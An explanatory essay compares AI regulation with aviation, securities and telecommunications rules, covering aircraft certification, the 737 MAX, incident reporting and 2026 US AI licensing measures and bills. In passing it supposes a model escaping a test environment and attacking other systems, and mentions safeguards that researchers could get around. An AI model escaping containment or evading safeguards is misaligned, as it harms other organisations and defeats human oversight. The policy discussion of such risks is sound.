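# Infrastructure-style and prescriptive AI regulation: what aviation, securities and telecommunications law can teach

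## Prescriptive rules and regulatory infrastructure

A prescriptive rule tells a company which specific actions to take or which design to use. Infrastructure-style regulation creates shared ways to observe, check and connect what companies do, and leaves most operating choices to them. Its tools include registries, standard financial filings, outside audits, incident reports and common technical interfaces. Regulators of aviation, telecommunications and securities (shares, bonds and other tradable investments) have decades of experience with such tools, and people considering how to regulate artificial intelligence now draw on that experience. When Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined the American debate in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* in 2024, the four dominant proposals were disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. All four have precedents in other industries.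 They also overlap, since a registry that can remove a product from its list is close to a licence.

### Four kinds of rule

Industrial safety has the clearest vocabulary for distinguishing types of rules. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, reported on safety regulation in high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. The federal pipeline regulator had asked for help choosing between types of rules. That choice is hard when disasters are so rare that accident records give little evidence of whether a rule works.

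The National Academies' chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies binding commands in two ways. A command may fix the means (inspect the equipment at set intervals) or the ends (keep emissions below a limit). It may also target one link in the causal chain that leads to harm, which the committee called the micro level, or the whole risk, the macro level. The hundreds of federal car safety standards work at the micro level, with separate rules for lights, braking, stability and occupant protection. American fuel-economy law works at the macro level. Carmakers must reach a set average across their fleets, but they may do so by changing weight, engine size, aerodynamics or the mix of cars they sell.

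| | Commands a means | Commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| One link in the causal chain (micro) | Install a particular type of valve. Usual label: prescriptive | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. Usual label: performance-based |
| The whole risk (macro) | Set up and carry out a safety management programme. Usual label: management-based | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. Usual label: general duty or liability |

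An inspector can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but such rules are rigid and address the harm that worried the legislator only indirectly, since a plant can have the right valve and still explode. Prescriptive rules also preserve the assumptions of their time. In comments to the White House science office that argue for light regulation of AI, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) pointed out that a US standard requires a car's brakes to be operated by a foot control. That requirement assumes a human driver. ICLE would rather have the maker of a self-driving car show that the vehicle can hold its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. That would be a performance-based rule, which sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the regulated party.

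Performance-based rules depend on measurement, which can be expensive or unreliable. Management-based rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to plan, document and review how they handle their own risks. The regulator doesn't need to know the right precautions in advance, but it needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and small firms may lack people who can write one. General duties and liability target harm most directly, but they are enforced mainly after it has occurred. A firm may give too little weight to a disaster it has never experienced, or go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage.

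In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese, a member of the National Academies committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, complained that regulators had for years used the words "prescriptive" and "performance-based" without being clear what they meant. Some people call management-based rules performance-based, although such rules set no level of performance. Management-based rules are also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, because they dictate how managers must plan. It helps to classify individual commands rather than whole laws, because one statute can contain hundreds of commands of different types. The committee observed that regulators tend to combine management-system rules with narrower rules on particular hazards.

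### Which rule fits which industry

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls technology-based, apply at the acting stage, performance-based rules at the output stage, and management-based rules at the planning stage. Which type works depends on what the regulator can find out at reasonable cost. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good method once and require every firm to use it. If the regulator can measure the harmful output cheaply, a performance-based rule lets each firm look for the least expensive way to reduce it. Management-based rules are most justified where firms differ widely and the output is hard to measure.

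Food safety is the main example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which misses most microbial contamination. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a requirement that meat plants plan how to control hazards. A plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep extensive records. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The plant still chooses the limits and the technology, and it needs no approval before it starts.

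Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in the same category as food. They argue that AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for a regulator to prescribe the right design, and that there are too many potentially harmful outputs for an outsider to monitor. Their example of a prescriptive rule that misfires is a ban on using race as a variable. A system can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from checking whether it does. They call fixed rules about designs or outcomes "guardrails" and management duties "leashes", because a leash allows movement but works only while somebody holds it.

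The European Union's AI Act combines prescriptive rules with regulatory infrastructure. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 10 sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data, and Article 9 requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems. Coglianese and Crum do not object to this mixture. They would accept a narrow prescriptive rule for a well-understood danger, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

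Some evidence from other fields supports requiring companies to manage their own risks. Studies found fewer foodborne illnesses after food-planning rules took effect, and less toxic air pollution in states that required pollution-prevention plans. It is less certain that these results carry over to AI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) objects that people understand the risks of food safety well. Where they do not, a duty to manage one's own risks also lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield classifies the AI Act's risk-management duty as "command-and-control", the traditional name for law that dictates conduct, while Coglianese and Crum see it as a leash.

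### Frontier models, open weights and evaluations

The AI models at issue are large neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result into text or some other output. A training process, not a programmer, finds these operations by trial and error from data, and the developer stores them as numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers can trace a fault in an aircraft's autopilot to lines of code that somebody wrote, but a neural network has no such code to read, so people learn what a model will do largely by trying it out.

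A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each law sets its own threshold, and these thresholds become outdated. In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and developers have long since passed it. They chose that level mainly because it was the point at which government no longer knew what companies were building, rather than as an estimate of where danger begins.

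An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run. A company that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies, whereas the many companies that keep their weights private and sell access over the internet can change or withdraw a model at any time. Hadfield noted that many open-weight models were made using data and methods that the public has never seen.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, or a red-team exercise, in which people try to provoke dangerous or forbidden behaviour. Good evaluations take a lot of work. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, which builds evaluation tools, writes in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, often spends person-months on a single suite of evaluations. Its testers run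 many trials, have people attempt the same tasks for comparison, and review the results by hand to see why a model failed.

Outside testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot see which filters shaped those answers or whether the company altered the model afterwards. Gasser (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, raised the more general worry that competitive pressures shape both AI models and the tests used to check them. An audit is broader than an evaluation because an outside party examines whether a firm's statements or practices meet a stated standard, and may use evaluation results as part of the evidence.

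### Legal infrastructure

Most debate about AI law is about substantive rules, meaning the limits developers and users should face. Hadfield distinguishes these from legal infrastructure, which consists of the rules, institutions and processes that create and implement substantive rules. For example, a company register lets a customer who wants to sue, in any kind of dispute, confirm that the company legally exists and find out where to send the court papers. Land registers let owners borrow against their property. Hadfield wants equivalents for AI, including a national registry of frontier models, identification for AI agents that act on their own in markets, and licensed private regulators that compete for business.

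Hadfield's concept is broader than infrastructure-style regulation because it also includes courts and the machinery for making rules. The National Academies scheme classifies rules by the content of their commands. Hadfield's concept adds the separate question of what apparatus exists to check whether anyone obeys those commands and to act if they do not. The National Academies committee also distinguished a rule's design from the means of enforcing it, treating permits, inspections, audits and the handling of incident reports as compliance strategies that a regulator can attach to rules of any design.

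Registration shows that the two questions are independent, because a government can build a registry without committing itself to light regulation. Patients can use a register of doctors to check who is qualified. The register also makes strict professional standards enforceable, because a doctor who loses registration loses the right to practise. Hadfield's model registry would start with no safety standard and would require only a confidential disclosure to government. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an off-switch. If a legislature later set rules for how developers must train AI agents, regulators could use a registry of agents to enforce them.

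Strict regulation also relies on infrastructure. Aircraft certification, in which the regulator approves a design before anyone may use it, needs a great deal of it. Some prescriptive rules need almost none. For example, an inspector can see whether a factory has put up a required warning sign. A general duty to avoid harm may likewise rely only on the courts.

A law is infrastructure-style regulation, then, only if it sets up the regulatory apparatus and also leaves most operating choices to companies. American law on commercial human spaceflight comes close. Under a 2004 act, the Federal Aviation Administration licensed launches and could investigate accidents. Operators had to tell passengers the risks in writing, disclose the vehicle's safety record and obtain informed consent. For years the act also barred the agency from writing safety rules for the vehicles' design unless a serious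 incident occurred. ICLE credits this restraint with the growth of a private space industry. That may be right, but the industry had other reasons to grow, and ICLE offers no comparison that would separate their effects from that of the restraint.

### Accounts, road markings and logs

Accounting standards are a harder case for the definition than spaceflight. They prescribe in detail how a company must measure and present its income and debts, but the company still decides what to make, whom to hire and what to charge. Investors get figures that they can compare across companies. The standards are therefore infrastructure, even though they consist of prescriptive rules about reporting.

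Coglianese and Lazer, however, classify disclosure duties by their purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the regulator may prescribe its format or require the result. If the purpose is to make managers notice the harm they cause, the duty is an elementary management-based rule. An accounting standard can serve both purposes to some degree. A company that must show a debt in its accounts may decide to borrow less. The standard leaves that decision to the company, whereas a legal cap on borrowing would not, so only the standard belongs with infrastructure.

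Road markings are harder to classify. A line down the middle of a road lets strangers share it without negotiating, and drivers still choose where to go. But where the law forbids drivers to cross a solid line, the same paint also marks a prescriptive rule. The classification therefore depends on each duty and who bears it. The highway authority's duty to use one standard pattern creates infrastructure, while the driver's duty to keep to one side is mildly prescriptive. The duties in a technical standard for AI likewise need to be separated, because the standard may help systems work together and may also require developers to build them in a particular way.

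A duty to keep logs, meaning dated records of what a system did and who used it, prescribes an action. The National Academies committee lists document retention among its examples of means, and the American meat rules include record-keeping in a management-based scheme. Such a duty also creates infrastructure if outsiders can use the logs to check what happened, for example when an investigator can obtain them after an accident and read them in a format that all developers share. Logs that stay on a company's own servers in a format nobody else understands add work for the company without making such checks possible.

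A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, as Coglianese and Lazer described it, falls somewhere between. Firms had to plan how to use less of the chemicals and report on their planning to the state, and a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan. But firms did not have to follow their plans, and the plans stayed confidential, so neighbours could not inspect them.

### The historical claim and the engineering claim

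The case for governing AI through infrastructure relies on a claim about engineering and a claim about history. The historical claim is that regulators governed aviation, securities and telecommunications through infrastructure rather than by dictating what operators do. A list of registries, filings and incident databases cannot establish this, because infrastructure can support strict rules as well as light ones. One would also have to show that prescriptive rules played a minor part. Such rules certainly exist in aviation, where American law requires pilots to hold and carry a pilot certificate and to have a medical certificate. How much they matter compared with the infrastructure is harder to judge, and the answer may depend on whether one counts rules, costs or lives saved.

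The engineering claim is that regulating AI lightly takes more engineering than regulating it heavily. One premise is that "we can't regulate what we can't measure", as Steinhardt writes in *Building technology to drive AI governance*. American fuel-economy standards, for instance, became possible because engineers had built machines that simulate road resistance and so give repeatable measurements. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for investment in "auditability" research, the technical work that would let outsiders check a model at all.

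None of this yet shows that light regulation needs more engineering than heavy regulation. One argument for the claim is that a regulator who stops dictating the method may have to measure the result. Management-based rules are evidence against it, because they can work where measurement is poor. Heavy rules can also require technology that does not exist. Guha and colleagues give the example of a duty to watermark AI output with a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-made, when experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. A fair test would compare the tools that a detailed rule and a light rule would each need to reach the same level of safety against the same harm.

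## Approval before use: aircraft certification and AI model licensing

No American airline may carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. This approval, called type certification, is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators governed aviation through infrastructure rather than by dictating what companies do. It is also what many people have in mind when they propose that governments approve AI models before release, which a bill and a draft bill in the US Congress would now require.

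### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

Aircraft certification starts with an application that describes the design. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years. A manufacturer that takes longer has to apply again or accept newer rules.

The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application. If the design has a feature the rule-writers did not foresee, the FAA publishes extra requirements for it, called special conditions, as it did in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787.

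Next the manufacturer shows that the design complies with each rule. It proposes a method for each one, such as a calculation, an inspection, a laboratory test or a flight test, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. FAA pilots fly the aircraft once the agency is satisfied that it is safe enough to test. The manufacturer signs a statement that the design complies, and the FAA issues the type certificate if it agrees and finds no other feature that would make the aircraft unsafe. The certificate covers only the design, so the factory needs a separate production approval and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

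After certification, the manufacturer must still report certain failures to the FAA and supply maintenance instructions. If a dangerous fault appears, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner to inspect or repair the aircraft within a set time, or before the next flight if the danger is urgent. The FAA must also approve significant design changes, but the parts that the manufacturer leaves unchanged can often stay under the older rules. In 2017, for example, the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate.

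### Prescribed dimensions and permitted probabilities

Much of the American rulebook for airliners is prescriptive. For example, one common type of emergency exit must be at least 24 inches wide and 48 inches high, and the structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load the designers expect in service. Other rules are performance-based. The manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, but it may arrange the cabin as it likes to achieve this. In 2017 the FAA replaced many of its detailed design rules for small aeroplanes with performance-based ones, partly because the old rules had made it slow and expensive to introduce safer equipment.

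The most ambitious performance-based rule requires that any system failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The number comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them.

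A manufacturer usually uses analysis to show that it meets this target, and the analysis can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The special conditions for the batteries had been in place for more than five years.

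### Three billion hours of testing

For software the difficulty is worse. Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Suppose also that testers have seen no failures and want 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion per hour. They need a test so long that a program with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

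e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

That is about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would still take 340 years. If the program fails once and its programmers repair it, it is a new program, and strictly speaking the count begins again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and considered ways around it. Hardware engineers can duplicate parts. If two independent parts each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion, and engineers can measure the failure rate of a single part in a laboratory. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. Programs written by separate teams do not fail independently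 either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing alone cannot establish the failure rate that the rule for catastrophic failures implies, but it still finds faults and can support more modest claims. For example, a thousand computers running for about four months could show a failure rate below one in a million per hour.

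### Examining how the software was made

Aviation regulators look at how a manufacturer develops its software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. The severity determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
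|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition in the code, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 | Every possible outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set coverage of the code |
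| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

At the higher levels, the developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to the requirements so that no code lacks a purpose. An independent check is a review by someone other than the author of the work.

DO-178C is a management-based rule in form, though a detailed one. The developer still chooses the programming language and the design, and may propose a different method if it can persuade the FAA. The standard does not convert its levels into failure rates. Regulators accept Level A work where they want at most one failure in a billion hours, but nobody has shown that Level A work achieves that rate. Investigators have seldom traced an airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements. This is encouraging, but airliners also have backup systems,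 trained pilots and cautious engineers, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the standard itself contributes.

The method also depends on a reviewer being able to trace every line of code to a requirement, and a neural network has no code that can be traced this way.

### Letting the manufacturer certify

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test report, so American law lets it delegate this work to private individuals and companies. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them on a manufacturer's payroll, who reported their findings to the agency. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a company instead, which then chose and managed the employees who would act for the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees.

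The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The final version relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing could use just one sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

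False sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS worked as specified, so checking its code against the requirements would not have revealed the danger, which came from a mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond.

Delegation made this mistake harder to catch. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of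 respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extended version of MCAS. A company could withhold information in the same way from a regulator that did all of its own checking. The amended certificate also mattered, because Boeing wanted the MAX to be similar enough to older 737s that pilots would need little retraining.

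Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act lets the FAA continue to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but the FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this role. Those employees may speak directly to FAA staff, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems that act without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

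An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect its members' pay and job security. The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

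### Approval schemes for AI

Requiring approval for AI models has had support within the industry as well as among its opponents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Legislators later moved towards a lighter requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines an approval scheme for AI modelled on those of the FAA and the American drug regulator. The scheme would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The paper identifies five difficulties: preventing deployment without permission, defining when a model is ready, making experiments on models reliable, giving plainly safe models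 a way out of the process, and keeping the scheme affordable.

Defining readiness is the hardest of these because it corresponds to the certification basis. When the FAA asks for a chance of catastrophic failure no greater than one in a billion, engineers have already listed the aircraft's systems and the ways each can fail. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and acts on its own on the internet.

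The European Union avoids part of this problem by regulating particular uses. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment under the AI Act. For most such uses, the provider checks its own work against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. An outside body, called a notified body, examines some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

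These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed an amendment that postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late, and without them providers would have had to work out for themselves how to meet the Act's general requirements. Frontier models need no such check before release in Europe. Their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

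### The American restrictions of mid-2026

The United States created something like a licensing system without passing a law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities by themselves. An earlier plan had set the access period at 90 days. The order called for a classified set of tests and gave the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models it covers. It also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

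Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with added safeguards that a US company had warned officials researchers could get around. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

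On 26 June a second letter exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos, but did not mention Fable. Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and the company first released it to about 20 partners. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026), two people familiar with the matter said that by July the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

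Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown lawyers in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Under the order, it also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, though three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Congress was considering a bill to grant the power that the department seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

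Aircraft type certification is strict, but manufacturers know in advance which rules apply and how they may show that they meet them. AI developers in 2026 had no comparable set of rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that in October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models were covered. According to a Politico report summarised in Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an opaque system in which officials decided more or less by feel. He also thought it had almost halted new releases. In the same report, companies said they hesitated to ask for clearer rules for fear of provoking export controls.

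The restrictions still had a purpose. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, releasing it first to the software's maintainers gives them time to fix them. A written rule could have set the same order of release, with criteria that developers could read beforehand and a way to appeal.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require an advanced AI system to meet safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme before it could enter interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme would also supply Congress with test data on which to base later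 regulation.

Two stronger proposals had appeared by December 2026. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Private organisations, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would assess the models. The SAFE AI Act, written by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Both proposals, like the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws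 in force.

The proposals also differ in when they require approval. MONITOR requires it before release, while the SAFE AI Act draft also covers internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model. A prototype aircraft can harm few people while it stays on the ground, but a model can do damage before release, for instance by breaking out of a test environment and attacking other companies' systems. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives this as a reason for acting. The developer may also use the model to build a more capable successor.

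The draft would go further than any aircraft rule by letting the government require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. The FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, but not how quickly manufacturers may improve their aircraft.

Other politicians would license the company as well as the product. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. Aviation also requires both kinds of approval, since an airline needs an operating certificate even if every aircraft it flies has a certified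 design. But Jayapal's framework does not yet define an "AI company", and it adds requirements on board seats and corporate ownership that have little to do with whether a model is safe.

### Arguments for and against a gate

Requiring approval before use makes most sense where later remedies would come too late. Regulators can ground a faulty fleet with an airworthiness directive, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a court cannot undo a large cyberattack. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a model is acceptable before anybody relies on it. An agency that acts afterwards has to discover the danger itself, often with less information than the developer has.

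Competition strengthens the argument for required testing. A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Schiff called this a collective action problem in a speech covered in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. If every company must pass the same tests, none loses customers to a domestic rival by running them, although foreign companies not covered by the law may still gain.

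Some in the industry accept this reasoning. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published proposals for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar finds this far too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Requiring approval before use is of little use to someone who thinks no test could justify approving such a system.

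Opponents of licensing AI models before use can point out that aviation's tests rest on a long history of accidents and an agreed account of how aircraft fail. Without these, a regulator might approve a dangerous model because it passed the wrong tests, or refuse a useful one for no good reason. The approval could then mislead people. Airlines and passengers trusted the 737 MAX partly because the FAA had certified it. This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can test much more directly whether a model helps an untrained person attack a computer network than whether it would resist human control in circumstances that nobody has yet created.

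A more practical worry is the government's capacity to test models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, assesses a pre-release gate that OpenAI proposed. It concludes that such a gate would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute adds, direct government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

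The FAA delegated work to Boeing's employees because it could not do that work itself, and it then missed an important design change. The MONITOR Act's verifiers would at least work outside the developer, although it matters who chooses and pays them. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would work for the government, but they would depend on the company for access and explanations, much as FAA engineers depended on Boeing for an accurate account of MCAS. Under either arrangement, the government would still need staff who understand the technology well enough to notice what a company has left out.

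Timing is a harder problem because AI models change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in 2012, received it in 2017, and expected to sell the aircraft for decades. AI developers release new frontier models within months of the last ones and change them after release. A review as long as the FAA's would block nearly every model, but the 30 days in the executive order leave little time for careful evaluations, which can take person-months of work. Regulators would also have to decide when an altered model needs a new review. A high threshold would let developers reach a very different model through a series of small changes, as Boeing did with an airliner first certified in 1967, while a low one may delay security repairs by putting them in a queue for review.

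The power to withdraw approval may matter as much as the power to grant it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months after the first. The SAFE AI Act draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, the Secretary would have few of the draft's means of finding out which models were dangerous.

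## Incident reporting and accident investigation

A regulator can halt a dangerous aircraft or AI model only if somebody notices the danger and reports it. American aviation built its main channel for such reports after an accident that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their approach clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

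The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it had arranged for NASA, which also does aviation research, to receive the reports instead. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an FAA circular, explains that NASA could keep reporters anonymous and that anonymity would bring in more reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site.

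### How a pilot reports a near miss

Suppose a controller clears an airline captain to descend to 11,000 feet. The captain sets 10,000 by mistake and passes within 500 feet of another aircraft. Nobody is hurt. The captain fills in a NASA form describing what happened and why. Controllers, flight attendants and mechanics have their own forms, and anyone else may report too.

The captain's name and contact details go on a separate strip. NASA staff may use it to ask for more detail. They then stamp the strip with the time, send it back as a receipt and keep no copy. They also delete anything else in the report that could identify anyone involved. If the hazard is urgent, such as a confusing chart that other crews are using that day, NASA sends the FAA a version without names. NASA puts reports into a public database that researchers can search, and it publishes a monthly bulletin for pilots.

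The FAA may still learn of the captain's mistake from the controller or from radar records, and it may find that the captain broke a rule. But it will not fine the captain or suspend the captain's certificate if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the captain in violation during the previous five years; and the captain sent the report within ten days. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

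AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, observes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file a report to obtain this waiver. The incentive exists only because pilots work under detailed rules and can lose their certificates for breaking them. ASRS therefore receives some of its reports because of prescriptive rules, even though it looks like pure infrastructure and sets no rules for flying itself.

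Because reporting to the database is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting. The reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure but unreliable for measuring how often they occur, a limit that matters for anyone copying the database.

### Recorders and an investigator without rule-making power

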